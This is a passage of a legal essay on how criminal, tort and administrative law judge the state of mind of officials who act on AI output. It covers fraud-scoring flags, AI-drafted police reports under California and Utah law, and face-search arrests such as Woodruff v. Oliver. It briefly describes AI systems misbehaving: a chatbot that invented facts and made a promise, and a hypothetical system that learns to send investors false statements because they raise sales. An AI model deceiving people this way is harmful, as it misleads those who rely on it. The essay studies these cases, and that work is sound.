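# Mens rea and AI: how the law judges officials who rely on a model's output

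## What the law asks about an official's state of mind

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind that the law requires before treating a person as at fault. The term comes from criminal law. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that prosecutors must generally prove both a wrongful act and a culpable mental state. Judges ask similar questions in tort, the law of civil claims for harm, and in administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers. Mens rea is a convenient name for the mental states at issue there too.

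An official is anyone who exercises public power, such as a police officer, benefits caseworker, judge, minister or military commander. Many officials now consult an AI system's output when they make decisions. The older tests for fault assume that the official looked at the facts and formed a view of them, but an officer who arrests someone because a computer produced a match may have looked only at the match. Understanding what that changes requires knowing how the tests work when no computer is involved.

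### The ladder of fault

Lawyers usually rank states of mind from most to least blameworthy. The best-known ranking is in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges, published in 1962 for state legislatures to adapt. According to the legal scholar England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, the code's definitions of fault have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of it. Section 2.02, which UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reprints, names four levels: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which requires no fault, comes below them. England and Wales have no such code, and judges there developed the definitions case by case. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024) collects them for trial judges to use when directing juries.

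Suppose a man burns garden waste near his neighbour's wooden shed, and the shed burns down. An onlooker would see the same events in each of the following versions, and only the man's state of mind changes or, at the lowest level of fault, his care.

A man who burns down a shed because he wants it gone acts purposely under the Model Penal Code, since burning it is his "conscious object". English judges would say he intends the result because he acts in order to bring it about, even if his chance of success is small.

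**Knowledge.** He wanted only to get rid of the waste, but he had heaped it against the shed wall and realised that the shed was practically certain to catch fire. Under the Code he acted knowingly, which is one level below purpose. An English jury may find that he *intended* the damage, provided it was virtually certain and he knew it was. Lawyers call this oblique intention. He therefore could not be convicted of an American offence that requires purpose, but he might be convicted of an English offence that requires intention. Maddison and colleagues advise judges to keep to "virtual certainty" and avoid looser phrases such as "very high probability".

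Knowledge can also concern a fact, such as who owns the shed. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. New Jersey's version, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), includes awareness of a high probability in its definition of knowledge. English judges apply a stricter test. In *Saik* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that knowledge means true belief.

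**Recklessness.** A man builds a bonfire several metres from a shed while the wind is blowing towards the shed. He realises that a spark might carry but lights the fire anyway because he wants to finish before dinner. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Under the English test, from *R v G* (2003), he must have been aware of the risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The English test sets no minimum size of risk.

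**Negligence.** He never thinks about the wind, though any sensible person would have checked it. For a conviction, the Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that can make him liable in tort. English criminal law seldom punishes carelessness, but gross negligence manslaughter is an important exception. Police and prison officers can commit it when someone dies in their custody, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* guidance.

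**Strict liability** requires no culpable state of mind. Suppose a man lights a fire, checks the forecast, keeps a hose running and stands guard, but a freak gust carries the fire across his boundary. If a local rule makes anyone whose fire crosses a boundary liable, he is liable. The Code limits strict liability to minor offences and to statutes outside the Code whose drafters plainly meant to impose it. In English law, even a reasonable mistake of fact is no defence to a strict liability crime.

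Proof of a higher level of culpability satisfies any lower one, so a man who burned a shed on purpose can be convicted of reckless damage. When a criminal statute names no mental state, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness.

### What this person thought, and what a reasonable person would have thought

Purpose and knowledge are subjective, so the court has to determine what the defendant actually intended or knew. Negligence is objective, because the court compares him with a reasonable person, whether or not he noticed the risk. Recklessness combines the two. Whether he saw the risk is a subjective question, but the court judges whether he was justified in taking it by an objective standard.

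English law has used both objective and subjective tests of recklessness. In *Caldwell*, decided in the early 1980s, the House of Lords held that a person could be reckless without having given any thought to an obvious risk, which made the test objective for such defendants. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions* traces the "tremendous controversy" that followed, which ended when *R v G* overturned *Caldwell*. The defendants in *R v G* were two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set light to newspapers behind a shop. Lord Bingham wrote that it was "neither moral nor just" to convict a person because of what someone else would have foreseen.

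The drawback of that choice is clearest when someone makes an honest mistake. If the man thought the shed was his own, he is not guilty of criminal damage in England, even if the belief was foolish, because he neither meant to damage another person's property nor saw a risk of doing so. If the offence were one of negligence, his mistake would help him only if it was reasonable.

Jurors infer a defendant's state of mind from what he did and said before, during and after the event, so his own account does not settle the matter. The less reasonable a claimed mistake is, the less likely jurors may be to believe he made it. The obviousness of a risk can be evidence that he saw it, but never conclusive proof. For an official, the evidence would be things like emails, training records and the log of which screens he opened.

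### What turns on fault in each field

In criminal law, a person's guilt depends on fault, and very often so does the maximum punishment. In England, an attacker who shatters someone's jaw faces up to life imprisonment if he intended serious injury, but no more than five years if he foresaw only some physical harm. The English committee that defended this gap described "a definite moral and psychological difference" between the two crimes.

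Tort is mainly about compensation, so a careless driver and a spiteful one owe the same repair bill. Fault usually determines whether the defendant pays and has less effect on how much. However, English courts can add exemplary damages, meant to punish, when government servants act oppressively or unconstitutionally. The tort of misfeasance in public office also requires more than carelessness. The claimant must show either that the official abused a power in bad faith, intending harm, or that the official knew of, or was recklessly indifferent to, both the illegality of the act and the likely injury.

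In the United States, people who sue officials for violating the Constitution also have to get past immunities. Qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Since *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the test has been what a reasonable official would have known, so private malice does not by itself defeat the immunity. Absolute immunity bars the claim whatever the official thought. It covers judges for judicial acts, prosecutors for presenting a case in court, and legislators for legislative acts.

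In administrative law, by contrast, a court on judicial review can set the decision aside and make the public body decide again, usually without anyone paying damages. One ground is bad faith, which means dishonesty or malice. Another is improper purpose, which means using a power for an end that the legislature did not grant it for. A licensing officer does this by refusing a café a licence because its owner campaigned against the council. An official can also do it in good conscience, by misunderstanding what the statute was for.

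Most grounds of judicial review require no proof of a guilty mind. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, lists the usual requirements: a fair procedure, freedom from bias, attention to all the relevant considerations and no irrelevant ones, and a reasonable or proportionate result. In its example of a spousal visa, the couple's relationship is relevant and the applicant's hair colour is not. It may be impossible to find out which factors an opaque model relied on, whereas a human decision-maker can be asked. An error in the model's output can also make the human decision unlawful even though the official meant well. It is therefore often easier to get a wrong decision overturned than to get somebody punished for it.

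### What the model gives the official

Officials receive model output in a few common forms, which can lead them to different beliefs. A score expresses a likelihood. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin judge who sentenced the defendant had a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether an offender will commit further crimes. The defendant argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge, partly because the score was not the only factor in the sentence.

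A flag marks a case for attention, such as a benefit claim that a system has sorted as possibly fraudulent. A ranked list orders candidates by how well they fit. When police compare a face from camera footage with stored photographs, the list can have a top entry even if the person in the footage is not in the database. Drafted text reads like a finished statement and often carries no sign of how reliable it is. The Law Commission points to lawyers in many countries who have filed arguments citing cases that a language model made up, with plausible names and references.

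Current law treats an AI system as a tool with no mind of its own. The Law Commission explains that such a system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and that where an offence requires knowledge, the question is whether the relevant person had it. A Chinese court took a similar position in a case about a chatbot that made up a university campus and then promised a user 100,000 yuan if it turned out to be wrong. According to Beijing Review (2026), the court held that the system "lacks civil subject status" and that its promise was not a contract.

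Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have barred recognition of AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*, and the sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma says he wants to stop companies shifting blame onto their software. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that the Kentucky proposal would also prevent anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. The pressure to treat AI as culpable comes from cases where it seems to have done what a culpable human would do. Florida's attorney general, who is investigating OpenAI over advice he says its chatbot gave a gunman, said that if the chatbot were a person, his prosecutors would be charging it with murder. Kaste (2026), in *Several states considering ban on legal personhood for AI*, notes that the law does not let them charge the chatbot.

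*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, argues that an AI system's lack of a mind matters less than it seems, because legal intent has never been a direct record of someone's mental state. Judges infer intent from circumstances and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, courts can assign a system's conduct to the people and organisations behind it without making the system a legal person. That seems right about who is responsible for the act, but it helps less with an offence that requires awareness. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay propose a targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences, but a prosecutor who relies on subjective recklessness still has to show that a person was aware of the risk.

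### Where reliance on a model strains the tests

The difficulty shows up in three places: what the official's belief is about, who holds the relevant awareness, and whether anybody has it.

A caseworker reads a fraud score of 87 out of 100 and stops a benefit. She knows that the score is high, but she does not know from the score alone that the claimant lied. If he was honest, she could not have known it, because nobody can know something false. She has a belief about a piece of software, and may or may not have formed a belief about the claimant from it. If she sincerely believed that he lied, the English rule on honest mistakes protects her against any charge that depends on intention, knowledge or recklessness as to his honesty, however weak her grounds. If she never formed a view about him, it is hard to say which of the usual categories fits her state of mind.

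Awareness may also be spread across an organisation. The official who bought the system may have read the vendor's accuracy tests, while the manager who chose the score at which payments stop sees the complaints. The caseworker sees only a name and a number. The Law Commission gives a commercial example in which a company lets an AI system write to investors unsupervised, and the system learns that false statements increase sales. Knowingly or recklessly making such statements is a crime, but knowledge is hard to prove because no employee read the messages. Recklessness is also hard to prove because the company might not have foreseen that particular risk, or might have thought it too remote to worry about. A company is generally guilty only if the law can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a relevant person. Putting a caseworker at the end of the process adds a person, but that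 person may know less than anyone else involved.

Officials may also trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The Law Commission describes a related complacency, in which operators start to assume that improving systems cannot fail and stop watching them. Subjective recklessness requires awareness of a risk, so an official who thinks the system infallible is not reckless in relying on it, and the case against her weakens as her trust grows. Lord Bingham's point about fairness is persuasive when the defendants are children playing with fire, but it is much less comfortable to apply to a trained official whose job included checking. She would be negligent, but that would make her liable only where negligence is enough for the offence or tort.

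Prosecutors can sometimes still prove the required state of mind. Knowledge of a risk counts even if the defendant had "suppressed it or driven it out", in Lord Lane's words from *Stephenson* (1979). Somebody who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it may be wilfully blind, which the law treats as knowledge. A warning on the screen or a training session on false matches would help to show that the official had once realised a match could be false. If nobody ever warned her, the prosecution's only evidence of this may be how obvious the error was.

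## Knowledge: what an official knows after reading a model's output

Some offences require proof that an official knew a particular fact, such as that a claim was genuine when she refused it, or that a sentence in her report was false when she swore to it. An official who has read a model's output knows what it contains, but such a charge usually depends on whether she also knew if the output was correct.

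### How sure a person must be

Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. This test is easier to meet than the Code's test for knowing a result, which requires practical certainty. In *Jewell*, a federal appeal quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the court defended the rule for facts by noting that in ordinary speech a person "knows" facts "of which he is less than absolutely certain".

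Not all American states have accepted the relaxed test. Delaware enacted it almost word for word, in the section that Justia's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) reprints. Missouri left it out of its criminal code, so prosecutors in *State v. Nations*, which Open Casebook includes, had to prove that the defendant was actually aware that a child was under seventeen. In Wisconsin, a person knows a fact if he believes that it exists, according to a comparison by the North Dakota Legislature.

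Australia's federal criminal code defines knowledge more strictly than any of these. According to the Attorney-General's Department's official guide to the code, *5.3 Knowledge*, a person knows a circumstance only if they are certain of it and consciously aware of it at the time. A caseworker who learned in training that her software was unreliable, but did not think of it when she opened the file, might not "know" it in this sense.

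The guide also quotes *Hall*, an English appeal about stolen goods. The judges said that a man may know goods are stolen when someone with first-hand knowledge, such as the thief, tells him so. A fraud model has no first-hand knowledge of a claimant. Its flag is closer to a statistic about people with similar claims, so what an official learns from it depends on the numbers behind it.

### What a flag is worth

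Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are false. Its model flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| All claims | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flagged claims, 160 are false, so a flag is right about 14% of the time. The model still helps, because a flagged claim is seven times as likely to be false as a claim picked at random. But most of the people it flags are honest, because honest claimants far outnumber dishonest ones. If 20% of claims were false, the same model would produce 1,600 correct flags and 800 wrong ones, so a flag would be right two times in three. An official who knows the model's error rates but not how common false claims are cannot work out how likely a flag is to be right.

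Suppose a statute makes it a crime for an official knowingly to withhold a benefit from a person entitled to it. Three caseworkers, Anna, Ben and Carol, each receive the file of a flagged but honest claimant and stop the claimant's payments. Anna has seen the table, Ben has heard only that the tool is "90% accurate", and Carol has heard nothing about it.

Anna knows that about 86 of every 100 flagged claimants are honest. Under the Model Penal Code, she was probably aware of a high probability that this claimant was entitled to his money, although the drafters put no figure on "high". She can still argue that she actually believed he had lied. Jurors might accept that if something else in the file looked wrong, such as an address that did not match, but they would be less likely to if she had only the flag, because she knew how little a flag proves. In Missouri the prosecution would have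 to show that she was actually aware that he was entitled to the money. Under the Australian code, the 14% chance that he had lied would probably mean that she did not know he was entitled to it.

Ben takes "90% accurate" to mean that a flagged claimant is 90% likely to have lied. The vendor's figure is true, since the model classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But nearly all of those are honest claims it did not flag, and a model that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. Ben has made an honest mistake of fact. Under section 2.04 of the Model Penal Code (as reprinted by UMKC School of Law), ignorance or mistake is a defence when it rules out the mental state the offence requires. Ben thought the claimant had lied, so he did not know the man was entitled to the benefit. The mistake need not be reasonable, as with the man who thought the shed was his own.

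Carol may have assumed that the computer was right, in which case her defence is the same as Ben's. If she never considered whether the claimant was honest, she was ignorant, and section 2.04 covers ignorance too. The Australian guide suggests that she could also be described as believing that the claimant had lied, because she acted as though he had. People similarly infer that a driver who turns the ignition key believes that the car will start, even if he never thinks about it. She lacks the required knowledge on either description.

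Anna, who understood the tool best, is therefore the only one of the three at serious risk of conviction. That is defensible as a judgement about blame, since only she could see that she was probably harming an honest man. But it gives agencies a terrible incentive to keep error rates from their staff, because knowing them exposes staff to prosecution. Wilful blindness, the rule against deliberately avoiding the truth, would not apply to Carol unless she had suspected something.

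Ignorance helps Ben only because of what the charge requires him to know. Suppose instead that he pays a flagged claimant out of pity, the claimant did lie, and Ben is charged with knowingly paying a false claim. Under the English test from *Saik*, knowledge means true belief, so Ben knew the claim was false even though he had a bad reason for believing it was. Johnson, by contrast, argues in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing* that the probability of harm in a criminal case depends on the difference between what a person knows and what he merely believes. On that approach, Ben knew there was a flag but merely believed that flags were reliable, so the relevant probability would be nearer 14% than 90%.

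If a chatbot misstates a residence rule and Ben concludes that the claimant does not qualify, he again lacks the knowledge that the charge requires. It would seldom help him, though, to have believed a chatbot that wrongly told him withholding the money was not a crime. The Code excuses reasonable reliance on an official statement of the law that later turns out to be wrong, such as a statute, a court decision or an interpretation by the responsible public body. A chatbot's answer is none of these, unless perhaps the agency had issued it as its own interpretation. For offences that a person must commit "willfully", however, Just Security explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the act was unlawful, so a sincere belief in the chatbot's answer could defeat the charge.

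The rule about results raises a further problem when there are many files. If Anna stops the payments of three flagged claimants, the chance that at least one of them is honest is about 99.7%, assuming that the cases are independent. A manager who has seen the table and orders staff to stop paying every flagged claimant can expect to cut off 980 honest people. The Code's definition seems to fit him, because he is practically certain of that result even though he could not name any of those people. But a minister who approves a motorway is also practically certain that somebody will die on it, and nobody thinks she knowingly killed anyone. Unlike the definition of recklessness, the definition of knowledge does not include a test of whether the risk was justified. A court that applied the definition of knowledge to the manager would have to find another way to distinguish him from the minister.

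### Signing a report that software drafted

A police officer who signs a report drafted by software vouches for the text as his own account of what happened, unlike Anna, Ben and Carol, who act on a flag without vouching for it.

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. Some understaffed Michigan police departments have adopted it, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and Axon advertises that it halves the time an officer spends on a report. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and the system transcribes it. According to Axon's user guide, officers can generate a narrative five minutes later.

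The digital-rights group EFF investigated the product in 2025 and found that a variant of ChatGPT writes the narrative from the recorded speech, not the video. The draft contains bracketed placeholders where the officer should add what he saw, but he can delete them. He then signs an acknowledgement that he has reviewed the report and made any edits needed to match his recollection, and pastes the text into the department's records system.

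Some errors are obvious. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report said an officer had turned into a frog, because the body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant there who said the incident taught his department the importance of correcting the drafts. EFF worries more about plausible errors. A suspect may say "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening, and the software may turn one of these into an agreement or a confession.

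Suppose an officer stops a driver at the roadside and asks whether he has been drinking. The driver mutters "yeah" while he hunts for his licence, and the model's draft report has him admitting that he drank. The officer skims the draft's four paragraphs, which sound much like his other reports, and signs them.

A prosecutor who suspects a lie in a police report would normally infer what the officer knew from the fact that he wrote it. An officer who types "the driver admitted drinking" must have had that sentence in mind, and he was at the stop, so if the driver admitted nothing, he very likely knew the sentence was false. This inference is much weaker when software wrote the sentence. The officer may remember the stop well and still not know that his report contradicts his memory, because he never compared the two.

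Omissions are even harder to notice. Stanley (2026), in the American Civil Liberties Union article *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company selling several police technologies has an interest in how reports describe them. It could train its drafting tool to omit its other products or describe them favorably. Every sentence in such a report might be true, so the officer who signed it might not notice what was missing.

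### What the officer swears to

Perjury generally requires an oath, and signing a police report does not necessarily involve one. The officer in the roadside example risks perjury if he repeats the false line in sworn testimony or a warrant affidavit, or if the law requires the report itself to be under oath. Section 129 of California's Penal Code, as given in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 129* (2011), makes it a crime to wilfully make a sworn report "knowing the same to be false in any particular", and an officer who never noticed the line did not know that it was false.

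A California rule might close this gap. Section 125, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*, treats an "unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a statement that one knows to be false. Read literally, the rule covers the officer, who swore without reservation to a line he had not checked.

The courts have not read section 125 quite so literally. In *People v. Bass* (1959), a man on trial for possessing narcotics testified that a doctor had given him the pills and a prescription. The doctor he named had never met him. Bass argued that he had not knowingly sworn to anything false, because he had been drunk at the time and had based his testimony on what was written on the prescription form. The California Court of Appeal upheld his perjury conviction, writing that at the very least he had spoken "rashly and recklessly about a matter which he did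 not know to be true". But it also said that section 125 must be read together with section 118, the main perjury offence, and distinguished Bass from someone who makes an honest mistake or "justifiably believed" what he said.

Like Bass, the officer at the roadside swore to what a document contained, but he had no evident wish to deceive. His lawyer would say that he honestly believed his report. The prosecutor would answer that the belief was not justified, because he had not read the line carefully and had signed a statement that he had. *Bass* does not settle this dispute, because the judges there were satisfied that the defendant was determined to deceive the court. An officer could avoid the difficulty by qualifying his statement, for instance by writing that the admission came from an automatic transcript and that he did not remember it himself.

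The officer cannot defend himself by arguing that he thought the line was unimportant, because under section 123 of the perjury chapter (reprinted by Justia), not knowing that a false statement was material is no defence.

### The disclosure laws and the missing drafts

California and Utah have both passed laws on AI-assisted police reports. California's SB 524, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 524*, added section 13663 to the Penal Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy that AI-assisted reports name the program used and carry the notice "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that he reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The notice is unlikely to count as a qualification under section 125, because it describes only how the report was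 written, and the officer still signs that the facts are correct.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the report to carry a disclaimer and its author to certify that he has "read and reviewed" it for accuracy. The certificate covers only what the officer did, while California's signature covers both his review and the truth of the report. In both states, the statement about review may be easier to enforce than one about the report's truth. An officer can be honestly wrong about whether a driver admitted drinking, but he can hardly be wrong about whether he read the report. If he signs without opening it, he knows that the statement is false.

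EFF found that Axon had told one police department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass safeguards meant to stop them submitting unread drafts. Neither statute makes it a crime to sign an unread report, and Utah's mentions only administrative discipline.

The laws differ most over drafts. In California, the agency must keep the first draft, meaning the text that the AI produced by itself, for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage went into it. Utah's law has no such requirement. A further Utah bill in 2026 would have made agencies publish their AI policies. It passed the Senate 28 to 0 but never became law, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

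A saved copy of the software's draft can help show what the officer knew. If the driver's false admission is in the draft, the officer failed to remove it, which suggests carelessness. If it appears only in the signed report, the officer added it himself, and a prosecutor can argue that he knew it was false, as with any report he wrote himself. Without the draft, an officer who added the admission can blame the software, and one who overlooked it cannot prove that the software wrote it.

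When EFF examined Draft One in 2025, the system did not keep the draft after the officer had pasted it elsewhere and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what he changed. In Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, an Axon spokesperson replied that officers remain fully responsible for the content, and that police had long saved only the final report. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, whose users do not have to keep every version. The comparison fails on the point that matters for perjury, because there is no doubt who wrote a false sentence in a word processor.

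EFF concluded that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the California bill. Now that the bill is law, police there cannot lawfully use the tool unless somebody saves the first draft. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026), a guide from the research organisation CNA, tells police chiefs elsewhere to prepare for similar rules and to check that their vendor contracts and record-keeping can meet them. *SB 524*, a note from the law firm AWAttorneys, stresses that the California law applies to tools that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types his notes into an ordinary chatbot may fall outside it. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI assistance, EFF reported.

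Evidence that officers know these tools make mistakes is easier to find. In Lafayette, Indiana, police spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in fields such as names and number plates. In an email that Forbes obtained and Techdirt quotes, an officer wrote, "I know it has inaccuracies that I will have to edit". An email like that would prove that the officer was aware of the risk, but not that he knew a particular entry was false when he signed it.

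## Recklessness: arrests after a face search

An officer may know that her software makes mistakes without knowing that it has made one in the current case. She then lacks knowledge of the error, but she may be reckless, because recklessness requires only that she was aware of a serious, unjustified risk and took it. American judges have had several chances to apply this standard to people who relied on a model, in cases about wrongful arrests after a face search. Most of these cases are civil claims under section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights.

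### From a photograph to a warrant

A face search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and turns it into a list of numbers, which it compares with the lists for stored photographs, such as police mug shots. It then ranks the stored photographs by similarity, whether or not any of them shows the culprit. A similarity score measures how alike two images are, which is different from the probability that they show the same person.

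An analyst reviews the candidates and may send one to the detective as an "investigative lead". The detective then looks for other evidence, often by asking a witness to pick the culprit from a photo line-up. If she thinks she has probable cause, she swears an affidavit, and a magistrate uses it to decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. A prosecutor may review the request first, but he also depends on what the detective wrote.

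*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), filed in a Detroit case, describes how face searches go wrong. Blurred images and hats that hide part of the face make a search less accurate. Studies have found more false matches for people of colour, women and young people, and the analysts who review the results may not catch the errors. A line-up is also a weak safeguard. The software selects the people who look most like the culprit, so a witness may well choose an innocent person because of the same resemblance.

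A witness's pick from a line-up is much weaker evidence when the innocent leads look like the culprit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one lead in ten is the culprit, and that a witness who sees the culprit in a line-up picks him 60% of the time. In 1,000 line-ups, witnesses pick 60 of the 100 guilty leads. If they pick an innocent lead only 5% of the time, they also pick 45 of the other 900, so a picked lead is guilty 57% of the time. But if the innocent leads are lookalikes, and witnesses pick them 40% of the time, they pick 360 of them, and a picked lead is guilty only 14% of the time. The detective hears a confident "that's him" in both situations, and she has no reason to treat them differently unless someone has explained the difference to her.

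### What a claimant must prove

An officer who gets a warrant that is valid on its face generally has a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. The main exception comes from *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). Police had sworn that two of a rape suspect's colleagues told them what he usually wore. The suspect offered to prove that the colleagues had never spoken to the officers who swore it. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant can challenge an affidavit if the officer included a falsehood knowingly or with "reckless disregard for the truth", and there would be no probable cause without it. Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The justices accepted that a sworn statement may turn out to be wrong, but said it must be "believed or appropriately accepted by the affiant as true".

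Defence lawyers still use the Franks rule as Franks did, to try to keep evidence out of a criminal trial. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief* (2026), from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, argues that an Ohio detective intentionally or recklessly made false statements when he applied for a warrant after a face search. In *Sykes v. Anderson* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, applied the same test to a claim for damages, and to omissions as well as false statements. The claimant must prove the officer's state of mind on the balance of probabilities. The judge then removes the false statements, adds the missing facts and decides whether the corrected affidavit would still show probable cause.

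"Reckless disregard" is harder to define. *Wilson v. Russo* (2000), a Third Circuit decision that the *Sykes* judges quoted, sets separate tests for statements and omissions. An officer makes a statement recklessly if she seriously doubted that it was true or had obvious reasons to doubt it. She omits a fact recklessly if she knew it and any reasonable person would have realised that the judge would want to hear it. On this approach, a detective who leaves out the face search is not excused because she thought it unimportant. The Sixth Circuit has at times been stricter with claimants, requiring evidence that the officer left the fact out to mislead.

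### Woodruff v. Oliver

On 29 January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that a gunman had stolen his car. He had spent part of the day with a woman he did not know, and he suspected her of drugging him and helping the thief. The next day a woman returned his stolen phone to a petrol station. LaShauntia Oliver, the officer in charge, took images of her from the station's security footage and asked for a face search. The search produced 73 candidates. An investigator, Nathan Howell, narrowed the list to one, Porcha Woodruff, and two colleagues approved his choice. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that nothing in the record explained how Howell had narrowed the list.

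Another detective put a 2015 mug shot of Woodruff in a line-up, not the picture the search had returned. The victim chose her and, when Oliver asked, said he was sure. Oliver read Woodruff's criminal history and wrote an affidavit. A captain and a prosecutor approved the request, and a magistrate signed the warrant.

Police arrested Woodruff on 16 February, when she was eight months pregnant. Oliver saw at once that they had the wrong woman, because the woman in the footage was not pregnant. Woodruff spent the day in detention, where she had contractions, and went to hospital after her release that evening. Prosecutors did not drop the charges until 7 March.

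Woodruff sued Oliver, and her lawyers pointed to three facts that the affidavit had left out.

| Missing fact | What Oliver knew | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| The line-up photograph was eight years old | Nothing showed that she knew its age | Not reckless, and not shown to be material |
| Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm | She had read the record that listed it, and had seen no tattoo in the footage | Perhaps negligent, but not reckless, and not material |
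| Woodruff was eight months pregnant | Nothing showed that she knew | Not reckless |

The tattoo was Woodruff's best point, because Oliver had both pieces of information before she wrote the affidavit. Judge Judith Levy answered that the record gave neither the size of the tattoo nor its exact position, so it might have been too small to see, faded, removed, or on a part of the arm that the camera did not show. Those are good reasons for thinking that a magistrate who knew about the tattoo could still have issued the warrant, but they are weak evidence of Oliver's state of mind. On that question, the judge simply found that Woodruff had not proved recklessness. She wrote that mentioning the tattoo might have been best practice and that leaving it out "may have been negligent". Under the *Wilson* test for omissions, the question would have been closer, because Oliver knew about the tattoo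 and a magistrate would arguably want to hear that a suspect had a tattoo the culprit did not seem to have.

Woodruff also argued that Oliver should have investigated more. Her house was a fifteen-minute drive away, and anyone who saw her there would have known that she was not the woman in the footage. The judge rejected this argument because a court assessing whether a warrant was valid on its face looks only at the affidavit. Woodruff's lawyers had also cited no law that required an officer to keep investigating when she knew of no evidence of innocence.

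This protects an officer who stops investigating early. If Oliver had driven to the house, seen a heavily pregnant woman and left that out of her affidavit, she would have been in serious legal trouble. She didn't go, so she had no such observation to omit. The caseworker who never learns her tool's error rate is protected in the same way when the charge requires knowledge. The protection is more surprising here, because recklessness is supposed to cover people who take risks without being certain of the facts.

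On 2 February police arrested a man who was driving the stolen car. He told them that the woman was called Trinidad Trinity and that they were friends on Facebook, though he soon said he did not remember her surname. The victim had also called her Trinidad. Woodruff's lawyers did not list this lead among the omitted facts.

Once Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she knew that police had arrested the wrong woman. She testified that she told her superior, tried to reach the prosecutor and told the magistrate at the arraignment. Two days after the arrest, she also applied for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records, swearing that there was probable cause and mentioning neither the pregnancy nor the tattoo. Police never carried out the search. The judge dismissed the malicious prosecution claim, partly because Oliver had tried to stop the case.

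### The question the judge left open

The ACLU argued in its brief that the search was too unreliable, and the line-up too dependent on it, to give Oliver probable cause. At a hearing in April 2025, Woodruff's lawyers said they were not making this argument, so Judge Levy declined to rule on it, though she called the ACLU's points compelling. *Woodruff* therefore does not hold that a face search followed by a line-up is enough for an arrest.

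It is also unclear what Oliver had heard about the risk. Detroit police had already arrested the wrong man, Robert Williams, after a face search in January 2020. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) opens its discussion of the technology with his case. In summer 2020 the city's police chief said that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone (quoted in *Williams v. City of Detroit, First Amended Complaint*, 2024). Proof that Oliver knew of this remark would have helped to show that she was aware of a risk. She could have replied that she had not used the software alone, because the victim had picked Woodruff out of a line-up. A claimant would then have to show that Oliver understood why the line-up added so little, which few officers are likely to have worked out for themselves. The chief's successor explained publicly that presenting the person who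 looks most like the suspect can taint a line-up, but only in August 2023, six months after Woodruff's arrest. Detroit has since barred its officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up.

Judge Levy added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity even if the face search had left her without probable cause. An official loses immunity only if she had "fair warning" that her conduct was unconstitutional, which usually means an earlier case with similar facts, and nobody had found one about face searches. When a court leaves the constitutional question open, as this one did, the next officer can still argue that no case has settled it.

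### When there is no warrant

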